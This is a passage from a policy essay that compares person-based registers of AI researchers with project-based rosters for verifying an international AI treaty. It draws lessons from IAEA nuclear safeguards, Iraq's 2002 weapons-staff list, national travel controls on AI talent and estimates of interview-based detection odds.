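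A researcher, her former company and the state might each have a reason to keep her off the register. She may want to avoid the interviews, and the company may want to protect its methods. If the state has recruited her for a covert project, it will want her left out more than anyone. A personnel file that the company compiles in 2029 is therefore weak evidence of what she did in 2024. A record that the company created in 2024, before anybody knew that a treaty would depend on it, would be much better evidence.

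Person-based coverage can continue long after a project ends, but its most practical form starts with information about projects. If states ran project-based coverage for several years before adopting a register, they could build much of the register by combining old project rosters. Someone who joined a declared training project in 2027 and left in 2028 would already have an entry with dates and a job description. Without rosters, the verifier would have to piece together her history from payroll, patents, conference talks and online profiles.

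The quality of the register would then depend on the quality of the rosters. If a developer left its contractors off a roster in 2027, they would still be missing from the register in 2035, when the error would be much harder to correct. Anyone who worked only on models below the threshold would need another route onto the register.

States could prepare before agreeing on a treaty. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations keep auditable records, including meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, and give inspectors selected items on request. A company might refuse to hand over its staff lists today but agree to preserve them.

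Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic escrow, a technique that could make preserved records more trustworthy. Each quarter, a company would run its project staff list through a mathematical function that produces a short digital fingerprint, and deposit only the fingerprint with an outside body. Nobody could recover the names from a properly made fingerprint. If a treaty later required the list, the company would disclose it and the verifier would recompute the fingerprint. If the list had changed since the deposit, the two fingerprints would not match.

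Escrow proves that a list is old but not that it was ever true. Harack and colleagues warn that a lie could stay hidden for a long time if nobody opens the deposits. They think it best to open some, ideally chosen at random or by the other side. For staff lists, this could mean disclosing one old list a year for the verifier to compare with published author lists and interviews.

### The objection that no list is complete

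The most serious objection to person-based coverage is that it is hard to prove a state is hiding nothing, a problem that already limits project declarations. Harack and colleagues argue that a verifier can rely on personnel controls only if nobody outside the list of covered people could do the forbidden work, and that a state could hardly account for everyone who might have learned how.

Gathering more information about the listed people does not show that the list is complete. Harack and colleagues consider an extreme version in which AI systems continuously monitor key personnel and judge whether their activities comply with the agreement. Even if the monitoring worked perfectly, the verifier would still need proof that no one else could break the rules. The system would also hold a detailed account of the country's most sensitive work, which would make it a very valuable target for spies.

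The controls also restrict personal liberty. Governments have limited where scientists could live and travel and whom they could meet, as the United States did during the Manhattan Project. Harack and colleagues think that such severe controls could work in some cases but would be politically difficult in liberal countries. Unlike Manhattan Project staff, who worked on a government weapon, many people on an AI register would have worked for private companies on products that were legal when they built them, and might since have moved to another field.

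Hardware is easier to count than people. An expert can create another expert by teaching her, which would leave no factory or sales record.

These arguments are convincing against any claim that a register accounts for everybody. If a verifier told its government that no covert project could exist because all 8,000 registered experts had lawful jobs, the government should not believe it. But a register can be useful without proving that no covert project exists.

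### What a partial register could still do

Scher and colleagues argue more modestly that there are few enough top AI researchers for it to be feasible to track "a significant fraction of them". Even partial tracking may deter some researchers, because someone who knows she will be asked about her next job may turn down an offer from a project she can't explain. A state that wants to avoid attention would have to recruit people who are not on the register, and if the register is well compiled, they will tend to be less experienced.

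A register based on careers in today's AI industry would be least useful against a small group pursuing a different approach to AI. Such a group might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and those people may never have worked at a frontier company. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort that involves many researchers and AI chips.

Harack and colleagues explain how imperfect checks can add up. Suppose a violator has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting past both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. A partial register would be much weaker than either check. If a covert project has a 20% chance of escaping chip monitoring and a 70% chance of escaping the register, adding the register to chip monitoring lowers its chance of escape from 20% to 14%, a real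 but modest improvement.

The calculation also depends on the two checks being independent, which they may not be. A state that can hide a data centre is probably also good at hiding its staff. In the worst case, every project that escapes the chip checks also escapes the register, and the combined figure stays at 20%. The register adds most when hiding people takes different skills from hiding machines, for example when the chips are underground but a dozen well-known engineers have stopped answering their colleagues' emails.

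A register can also produce leads. For example, nine registered specialists in distributed training might leave six employers within four months and all give the same little-known logistics company as their new workplace. There may be an innocent explanation, but under the draft treaty, another state could raise its concern, and the specialists' home state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. If the answer was unconvincing, the concerned state could ask for a challenge inspection of the company's offices. Once the treaty's Executive Council called for the inspection, the host state would have to grant access within 24 hours.

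This procedure has a weakness that no register could fix. The Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. Under that wording, either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. These are the two countries most likely to run a covert project, and a lead about one might therefore go no further than the other's intelligence service. The lead would still be of some use there, because looking for nine known people is much easier than searching an entire industry.

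### National rules that already follow people

Governments already restrict people because of who they are or what they know, although to protect their own technology rather than to reassure a rival. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China without a licence. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so the rule applies to an engineer from Arizona who takes a job in Shanghai, even if she never uses American equipment there. Older US rules on "deemed exports", which Scher and colleagues cite, restrict knowledge by requiring an American company to get a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national.

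The 2022 rule changed behaviour quickly, without a register. Within days, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its US employees to stop serving customers in China. People complied because they were personally at legal risk and could tell from a passport or residence permit whether the rule applied to them. But those documents are a poor measure of expertise. The rule could apply to a junior American technician but not to a Taiwanese designer in Shanghai with twenty years' experience. In October 2023 the department exempted most people working for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so a rule that had applied regardless of employer now depended partly on the employer.

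South Korea's law on national advanced strategic industries, in force since August 2022, is closer to a register of experts. A company that holds a designated strategic technology can ask the government to designate its key specialists. It can then sign contracts with them that limit moves to foreign competitors, and can request records of their foreign travel if it fears a leak. The law relies on employers to identify these specialists, which works because employers want to keep both the people and the secrets. Under an AI treaty, employers would often have the opposite incentive, because a company that expected each nomination to lead to inspections would nominate as few people as it could.

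China appears to have gone furthest with AI staff. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval for any trip abroad if the government considered them strategically important. According to Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, the report relied on anonymous sources and Reuters could not immediately verify it. China had long imposed similar limits on university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies, as 정 (2026) notes in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, and was now applying them to private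 companies.

According to a summary in Ground News' *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, officials decide whose travel to restrict by judging a person's strategic importance to the country, not her seniority or employer. This avoids the problem of misleading job titles, and a government can apply such a test to its own citizens without explaining it to anyone. The test would be hard to use in a treaty, because another state could not tell whether officials had left a name off by mistake, by design or because the person was unimportant. If the reports are right, though, China already has something close to a register of its most valuable AI staff, but it would be difficult to persuade it to share one.

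China's new border rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026, are a separate measure based on conduct. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that citizens who break the rules on importing or exporting technology can face an exit ban if the breach endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can face a ban of six months to three years after returning. Chinese officials say that ordinary travellers are not the target. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who warns that officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. A treaty register with a loosely worded entry condition would carry a similar risk, since a government could list a critic as an AI expert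 and cite its international obligations to justify restricting her.

The travel limits may also drive away some of the people China wants to keep. Citing Bloomberg's sources, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports that by late September the government had begun to require approval for trips by the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, and that it planned to cover more people. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. A treaty register could have the same effect if some countries stayed outside the treaty, because a talented graduate could move to one of them before doing anything that would put her on the register.

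Travel limits on families may matter more to a verifier than those on the experts. The draft treaty offers asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their relatives, so that a witness can report a violation without leaving anyone behind to face the consequences. That offer is worth much less to a witness whose husband and children need Beijing's permission to leave the country, even if she is allowed to attend an interview abroad.

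## What do nuclear safeguards, which are built around facilities, show?

Researchers who design rules for AI often borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use this analogy and concludes that it can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. But the nuclear record offers limited support for a treaty that covers AI researchers, because nuclear inspectors have worked for more than fifty years almost entirely without lists of scientists. The clearest exception is Iraq in 2002, which was then under UN sanctions and the threat of invasion.

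The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Under these safeguards, the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections and other checks to verify that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

### How inspectors balance the accounts

A comprehensive safeguards agreement applies to all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The IAEA's model text defines the objective of these safeguards as timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

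The state first sends the agency a report on all its nuclear material and the design of each facility that handles it. From the designs, the agency divides the facilities into "material balance areas", where it can measure what enters and what leaves. The state then reports the changes in each area every month, and the operator periodically measures all the material there. Inspectors check the reports against the plant's records and take their own measurements.

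Suppose an area starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg. The books should show 320 kg. If the measured total is 317 kg, the missing 3 kg is "material unaccounted for", which the agency reports together with the limits of accuracy. If the measurements are accurate to within 4 kg, a 3 kg gap may be only measurement error, but a 12 kg gap would need an explanation. This method works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 800 kg a year with a measurement error of 1%, the error alone is 8 kg, which equals a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

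Under nuclear safeguards, a state has to explain who is responsible for nuclear material accounting at each facility, and give a business address for anyone who uses nuclear material elsewhere, but it doesn't have to list the scientists or other staff. The amount of inspection also depends on the material, not on how many people a plant employs. For plants that handle plutonium, the model agreement allows up to 30 × √E person-days of routine inspection a year, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. The limit is therefore 600 person-days for a plant with 400 kg and 1,200 for a plant with 1,600 kg.

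Ignoring the staff makes sense if the material is the real obstacle to a bomb. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, explain that the negotiators who wrote the model agreement in 1970 and 1971 held this view. A physicist may know how to design a weapon, but she can't build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to reprocess its fuel, and producing highly enriched uranium takes an enrichment plant. If inspectors can account for all the material, they don't need to track where physicists work.

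Nuclear safeguards have a good record with declared material. Rosenthal and colleagues found in 2010 that there had been no significant diversion from declared stocks under any NPT safeguards agreement. But this record is reassuring only if the accounts include all the material in a country, and in Iraq they did not.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Al Tuwaitha, where it had declared two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a secret weapons programme. In other buildings at Al Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and tested equipment that enriches uranium with powerful magnets. Iraq also had larger plants, some still under construction, at undeclared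 sites.

The inspectors had missed all this largely because of their rules. On routine visits, they could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had come to see such requests as confrontational and as needing compelling evidence. At least one government suspected the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have acted on that suspicion even if it had heard of it.

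Iraq didn't have to report everything it was doing, either. It produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate from its own ore, but full accounting began only once uranium reached a purer form. Iraq could also lawfully leave out workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, because the workshops handled no nuclear material. A state didn't have to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant, by which time it might have finished the building.

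Rosenthal and colleagues describe the problem using two terms that any declaration system needs, correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if inspectors can account for everything on it, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The IAEA had concentrated on correctness and paid little attention to completeness.

Listing the staff of Iraq's declared nuclear facilities would not have helped much, because the list would have named the people who ran two reactors and a laboratory but nobody who worked only in the secret buildings next door. A roster for a declared AI project would have the same gap. A register of Iraq's nuclear physicists and engineers might have been more useful, because inspectors could have asked why so many of them worked at a site with so little declared activity. But someone would have had to compile it before anyone knew there was a secret programme.

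### From declared material to the whole state

The agency's member states responded with a second agreement that a state can add to the first. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, requires states to provide much more information and lets inspectors into many more places.

| Subject | What the state provides | Information about people |
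|---|---|---|
| Buildings on a nuclear site | A description of every building and its use, with a map | None |
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the state funds, authorises or controls | A general description and the location | None |
| Other research of this kind, if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain wastes | The same, but the state need only make "every reasonable effort" | None |
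| Specialised manufacturing, such as centrifuge parts | The scale of operations at each location | None |
| Work outside a site that the agency thinks may be connected with it | A general description, on request and with "every reasonable effort" | The identity of the "person or entity" doing the work |
| Future plans | Approved plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years | None |

These duties fill several of the gaps Iraq had used. Inspectors now learn about the building next to the reactor and the workshop that makes rotors. But states still declare places or activities. The only mention of a person applies to a location the agency has already identified, and the state could name a company instead.

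The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", the right to visit places beyond the strategic points. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They are not allowed to use these visits to check every declaration systematically. They can go anywhere on a nuclear site, and can visit other locations to follow up a question or inconsistency.

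Under the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals and examine certain records, depending on the location. The Protocol does not list interviews, but the agency does talk to people in practice, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes interviews with scientists and employees as a complement to on-site inspection. Inspectors can learn a lot from these interviews without having a right to know where a scientist works next.

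The Protocol's definition of research also excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". Employing a theorist whose calculations might one day help a weapons programme therefore does not make an institute declarable. The negotiators could accept this exclusion because someone would still have to turn the calculations into equipment and material.

The IAEA has since moved further from judging facilities one at a time. Under its state-level approach, it analyses a country's nuclear programme as a whole, combining inspection results with public information and intelligence from other governments. By the end of June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the agency. For states with both, it can eventually draw a "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and they do not have to produce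 a register of their nuclear scientists to receive it. According to an EU statement to the agency's board in June 2026, 75 states had that conclusion and another 63 were still being evaluated.

Nuclear safeguards do not work without access. The IAEA's director general (2026) told its board in June 2026 that the agency had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium in Iran for a year. Inspectors still know from earlier accounts how much uranium they need to find. A verifier who lost contact with a country's AI researchers would have a list of names, but no comparable measure of what those people could produce in the meantime.

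### The names Iraq handed over

Inspectors had used former weapons staff as witnesses before 2002. South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons, and it allowed the IAEA to interview former managers and workers. South Africa had already decided to disarm and wanted other countries to believe that it had done so.

Iraq was much less willing to cooperate. Inspectors left in December 1998 and could not return for almost four years. On 8 November 2002 the Security Council adopted resolution 1441 (Arms Control Association, *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, 2002). Paragraph 7 entitled inspectors to a full list of the people "currently and formerly associated" with Iraq's work on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including staff of the laboratories and factories involved. Paragraph 5 gave them the right to interview anyone in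 private, inside or outside Iraq, and to help interviewees and their families travel abroad.

This covered people by career history. Anyone who worked on one of the programmes went on the list and, because of the word "formerly", stayed on it after leaving. But the duty was only to supply names, and nobody on the list had to report a change of job. In *An Update on Inspection* (2003), Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for chemical, biological and missile programmes, told the Security Council that interviews could fill gaps in the inspectors' knowledge, and that it could also be useful to learn that former weapons staff now had peaceful jobs.

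Blix asked for the list on 12 December, and Iraq delivered it on 28 December. It contained more than 500 names across all four fields, according to an IAEA press statement (2002). Blix told the Council on 27 January 2003 that it had about 400 names for the chemical, biological and missile programmes. The figures are compatible because his count left out the nuclear programme.

Blix compared those 400 names with more than 3,500 that the previous UN inspectorate, UNSCOM, had collected for the same programmes during the 1990s from interviews, documents and other sources. After he raised the matter in Baghdad, Iraq supplied about 80 more, but its list was still less than a seventh as long as UNSCOM's.

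The shortfall is strong evidence that Iraq had not named everyone "currently and formerly associated" with the programmes. Some of the gap may have come from disagreement about who counted as associated, since a weapons programme has drivers, clerks and technicians as well as scientists, much as an AI model has minor contributors as well as core ones. Some of UNSCOM's 3,500 may also have died or left the country. But these explanations would have to account for about 3,000 missing names, and the resolution explicitly covered former staff.

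The shortfall did not show that Iraq still had banned weapons. Blix told the Council that his inspectors did not presume either that Iraq had such weapons or that it didn't. RFE/RL reported that at the same meeting Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said his inspectors had identified no prohibited nuclear activities. According to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far* (2003), Blix's teams had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions by mid-February, after more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, although many banned items were still unaccounted for. The American-led search that followed the invasion in March found remnants of old munitions but no stockpiles. A government can evidently hand over a very incomplete list for reasons other than hiding an active programme, such as habit, poor records or a wish to protect its scientists from foreign questioning.

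Blix could spot the shortfall only because UNSCOM had spent years collecting names. An inspectorate without its own records would have had little reason to doubt that the list of 400 names was complete. The verifier of an AI treaty would find it easier to spot missing names at companies that publish contributor lists than at those that don't, and it would know least about a secret government project.

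Inspectors also got less testimony from the people named than they had hoped. By late January they had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews. All 11 insisted on speaking at the Iraqi monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present, although resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview them in private. Blix suggested that the 11 may have wanted proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike.

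### How far chips resemble nuclear material

If chips played the same role in AI that plutonium plays in a bomb, an AI treaty could also leave people out. There is a reasonable case for the comparison. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for an advanced model.

Scher and colleagues build on this similarity in Article V of their draft treaty, which would gather the vast majority of AI chips into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they were switched off. They cite the IAEA's monitoring of more than 700 declared nuclear facilities as a precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with certain preparations, most of the foreseeable difficulties in checking large training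 runs through their hardware are ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. It accepts, however, that chip-based checks cannot deal with every important risk from AI.

Critics reply that the resemblance is superficial. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no input that governments can restrict as effectively as plutonium and enriched uranium, and that computing power is only the closest equivalent. A LessWrong essay, *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, adds that large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity. AI chips have many more, and the same cluster could be used to train a banned model one week and to answer customers' questions the next, so verifiers need to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are.

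A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is equipment used to make a product, in this case a trained model stored as a file of weights. Accounting works for plutonium because anyone who takes 5 kg from a store leaves 5 kg less in it. Copying a file of weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Inspectors can count chips under a treaty, since nobody can copy a chip like a file, but they can't account for the models in the same way.

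Nuclear material also leaves physical traces. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign, but Rosenthal and colleagues describe how samples of its plutonium, and dust wiped from the equipment, pointed to several campaigns. A chip carries no such residue of the models it has trained, so proposals for AI treaties add workload logs or special hardware. It is even harder for inspectors to determine whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can validate against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

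The amount that matters is also much less stable for computing power than for plutonium. For nuclear inspectors, a significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kg. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the equivalent for plutonium would be a drop from 8 kg to about 300 grams in three years. Inspectors would then have to search for smaller stocks in more places each year.

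Chip accounting can therefore partly serve the purpose that material accounting serves in nuclear safeguards, but probably to a lesser extent each year. Nuclear verifiers can ignore a physicist because she can do little without material that inspectors are watching. An AI researcher also needs large clusters to train a frontier model today, but she depends on them much less if her contribution is a better method that someone else will use later.

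### What an inspector would see

Secret nuclear research tends to need unusual equipment. Rosenthal and colleagues list the machined magnet poles, ion sources, graphite collectors, centrifuge rotors and rotor test stands that Iraq's enrichment work required even where no uranium was present. For this reason, the Additional Protocol requires states to declare fifteen kinds of specialised manufacturing or construction. An inspector who sees rotor tubes in a workshop has evidence of possible enrichment work.

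An inspector with a nuclear inspector's rights might see only desks, laptops and a whiteboard at an AI laboratory. The researchers could run their experiments on rented chips in another country, and early experiments may need few chips anyway. The inspector would learn almost nothing about the team's work by looking around and taking samples, and would have to read the code and experiment logs or ask the people. The Additional Protocol extended nuclear checks to research that involves no nuclear material. If AI research leaves far less equipment to inspect, the researchers themselves become one of the few sources of evidence, which is the best argument for covering AI staff that can be drawn from the nuclear record.

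An exclusion for theoretical research would be riskier in an AI treaty than in nuclear safeguards, where years of engineering may separate a theory from a weapon. A new AI training method can begin as a mathematical idea and a few hundred lines of code, and a company that already has a computing cluster could try it at scale soon afterwards. But dropping the exclusion would bring many academics who have never trained a large model under the treaty.

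### Knowledge that moves with people

The model safeguards agreement sets detailed rules for when coverage ends. When a state exports nuclear material, the agency records the transfer, and safeguards in the exporting state end once the recipient has taken responsibility. Coverage also ends when the material has been used up, or is so diluted or hard to recover that nobody could use it.

Similar rules for expertise are difficult to write. If an engineer moved from London to Singapore, a treaty could require both countries to record the move, and Singapore could take over the duty to report on her, much as it would for a shipment of uranium. The record would show where she was, but Britain would have lost much less than if it had exported uranium, because her former colleagues would still have whatever she taught them. An inspector also cannot measure when her knowledge has stopped mattering,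 so officials would have to judge whether it was out of date.

Nuclear expertise also moves with the people who have it. Governments worried about this even though safeguards tracked nuclear material, and their effort to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs was separate from the safeguards agreements. A centrifuge designer who emigrates still needs an enrichment plant, which takes years to build and which inspectors may notice, whereas an AI engineer can join a company that already has the chips, or rent some.

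### Private employers

The Additional Protocol's treatment of private research would be a poor model for AI. States have a firm duty to declare fuel-cycle research that they fund, authorise or control. Their duty to declare other research is weaker and covers fewer subjects. That was a sensible compromise for an industry in which governments pay for or license most of the sensitive work. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a treaty that copied the distinction would apply the weaker duty to the research that matters most. Drafters could avoid this by making each state responsible for all frontier developers on its territory, whoever funds them.

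AI companies would probably resist inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. The Additional Protocol addresses this concern through "managed access", which lets a state arrange a visit so that inspectors do not see commercially sensitive information. A company can cover a machine or log out of a computer before inspectors arrive, but managing access to an engineer is harder because she may not know which of her answers would reveal a secret.

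### Who could compel the United States or China?

Iraq had little choice about naming its weapons staff. The Security Council passed resolution 1441 unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to impose binding measures. The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". The Council could not do the same to the United States or China, because both can veto its resolutions.

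Ordinary nuclear safeguards are no precedent for binding those two countries either. The NPT requires comprehensive safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognises could choose which Additional Protocol measures to accept. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with non-nuclear states. Great powers have often been slow to let inspectors in. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead.

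The threat of invasion may have been part of the reason Iraq withheld names, since Iraqi officials had reason to suspect that inspectors' questions would help an enemy. Stronger countries that face no such threat would therefore not necessarily withhold more. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to disarm and welcomed inspection as a way to build confidence. An AI treaty between the United States and China would also have to be voluntary, so South Africa may be the better guide to how American and Chinese staff would behave in interviews. The comparison is imperfect because South Africa had already dismantled its weapons and its former staff could describe a programme that was over, while American and Chinese engineers would be answering questions about methods their employers still used.

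## Which model is harder to evade?

Person-based coverage is harder to evade than project-based coverage in most of the cases that worry a verifier, because a developer that hides a project also hides the list of people working on it. This advantage is limited, because a register helps only if it includes the people on the hidden project and interviewers can learn something from them. A careful state can work to prevent both. Project-based coverage works better when a known company staffs a declared project with people the verifier doesn't know of.

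### Three violators and five routes

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret programme, something like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, although the verifier already knows these companies and they generally obey the law. A few rogue academics with little money might also continue banned work.

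A violator could try to avoid coverage in five ways. The table shows which model would be more likely to expose the violator, assuming that drafters adopt each model in its simplest form and that the verifier has no chip checks.

| Route | Covert state project | Established developer | Small rogue group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not declaring the project | Person-based, if the staff are on the register | Person-based | Person-based, if a member is on the register |
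| Staying below the compute threshold | Person-based, if the staff are on the register | Person-based | Person-based, if a member is on the register |
| Leaving key people off the roster | Person-based, if the staff are on the register | Person-based, if the register doesn't rely on the company's own lists | Does not arise, because the group keeps no roster |
| Using people who are not on the register | Neither | Project-based, if the project is declared | Neither |
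| Moving to a country outside the treaty | Person-based, but only for noticing that someone has left | Person-based, but only for noticing that someone has left | Person-based, if a member is on the register |

Some of these advantages are large and others amount to a percentage point or two.

### A company the verifier already knows

A company with declared data centres would find it hard to hide a large training run, because the chip records would show a large job that belonged to no declared project. Keeping each run below the threshold is easier and may not break the treaty. Under a purely project-based rule, the verifier then has no roster of the team and no right to question its members. Under person-based coverage, engineers with the relevant career history are on the register whatever the size of their runs, and an interviewer can ask why every run stays just below the threshold.

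A register also helps if the company declares a project but leaves its five best engineers off the roster. If the register is compiled from published papers and other employers' records, the verifier could see that five known specialists work for the company but aren't listed on any of its projects. Without a register, the verifier would have to find them in the access logs.

The advantage reverses if the company hires thirty graduates and a few programmers from a trading firm. Their careers would not put them on a register, but they all belong on the roster once they start work. A company subject only to a register could keep its well-known experts on harmless products, where interviewers would find nothing wrong, and give the restricted work to newcomers whom the experts advise informally.

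A company that mostly obeys the law is more likely to have one reckless team than a conspiracy of the whole staff. Scher suggests that companies periodically submit statements that no restricted research is under way or planned, each signed by five or more employees from different divisions. A roster would help the verifier choose the signatories. Scher thinks the statements would be cheap but useless against a highly competent adversary. But an ordinary engineer might well refuse to sign something she knew to be false, or at least start asking questions.

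### A small group with a few chips

A rogue group would declare nothing, so it would have no roster, and its experiments might never reach the threshold. A register would help only if a member had worked at a frontier company. How much this matters depends on how much computing power it takes to develop a useful idea.

The estimate, mentioned earlier, that researchers developed about half of recent innovations with less computing power than eight H100s comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements that developers had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each improvement, he added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and estimated the capacity of the hardware. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019,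 would also have ruled out only about half of the improvements.

The list includes the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors trained all the models in their 2017 paper with about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight older chips. A single H100, at the useful speed assumed earlier, could do the same work in about 28 hours. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring of training begins at 250 times that many operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the draft's threshold for monitoring hardware at 16 H100s, so a group with eight would not have to declare its cluster either.

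Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation to develop. Some of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a model to show that they worked. They could still require a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

These figures show what it took to introduce an idea, but testing whether it works in a frontier model can take far more. Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, leaving out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. Scher's evidence that many ideas fail at larger scale comes from two leading Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, and from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A group with eight chips could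 therefore have a dozen promising ideas but be unable to tell which two are worth using.

The hardware used to develop new ideas has also grown. Barnett found that it had roughly doubled each year, and projected that the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. This projection assumes that chips are plentiful. Under a strict limit, he expects researchers to stop unpromising experiments sooner and favour ideas that suit small machines. His study also omits post-training and everything that closed companies don't publish. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research.

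A rogue group could probably contribute an idea but would struggle to build a frontier model. The danger is that someone with more chips uses the idea. To catch this, Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for previously undisclosed methods, which would work whether or not the inventor was on any list. People who act out of ideology may also publish their results or organise events, so monitoring public sources might reveal more of them than a register would.

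### A government that hides its own project

Under a treaty, each state declares its own projects, so a state can avoid creating a roster for a covert project by not declaring it. Project-based coverage could still expose the covert project by accident if some of its staff also work on a declared one. Suppose 20 of the 200 people on a declared medical-imaging project spend half their time on secret work. The verifier can interview them about the imaging project, and one of them may be unable to account for the rest of her time. A state could avoid this by staffing the two projects with different people.

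A register at least gives the verifier someone to question. The chance that this exposes the project depends on the size of the register, the number of interviews and how much an interview reveals. Suppose a register has 5,000 names, 50 of those people work on a covert project, and the verifier interviews 250 people at random each year. With N for the names on the register, K for the covert workers among them, n for the yearly interviews and p for the chance that interviewing a covert worker exposes the project, the yearly chance of detection is approximately:

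P = 1 − (1 − np/N)ᴷ

Each person has a 250 in 5,000, or 5%, chance of being interviewed, so the chance of interviewing at least one of the 50 covert workers is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if each interview with a covert worker has only a 10% chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one interview exposes it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%.

| People on the list | Covert workers on the list | Chance of interviewing at least one | Chance of exposing the project |
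|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 on a register | 50 | 92% | 22% |
| 70,000 on a register | 50 | 16% | 2% |
| Any number, on rosters that omit the team | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The second row uses the rough figure for attendees of top AI conferences. Adding 65,000 people who have nothing to do with the project makes the same 250 interviews about a twelfth as effective. The verifier would need 3,500 interviews a year to get back to 22%. In the last row, K is zero, so the chance is zero regardless of the number of interviews or the skill of the interviewers.

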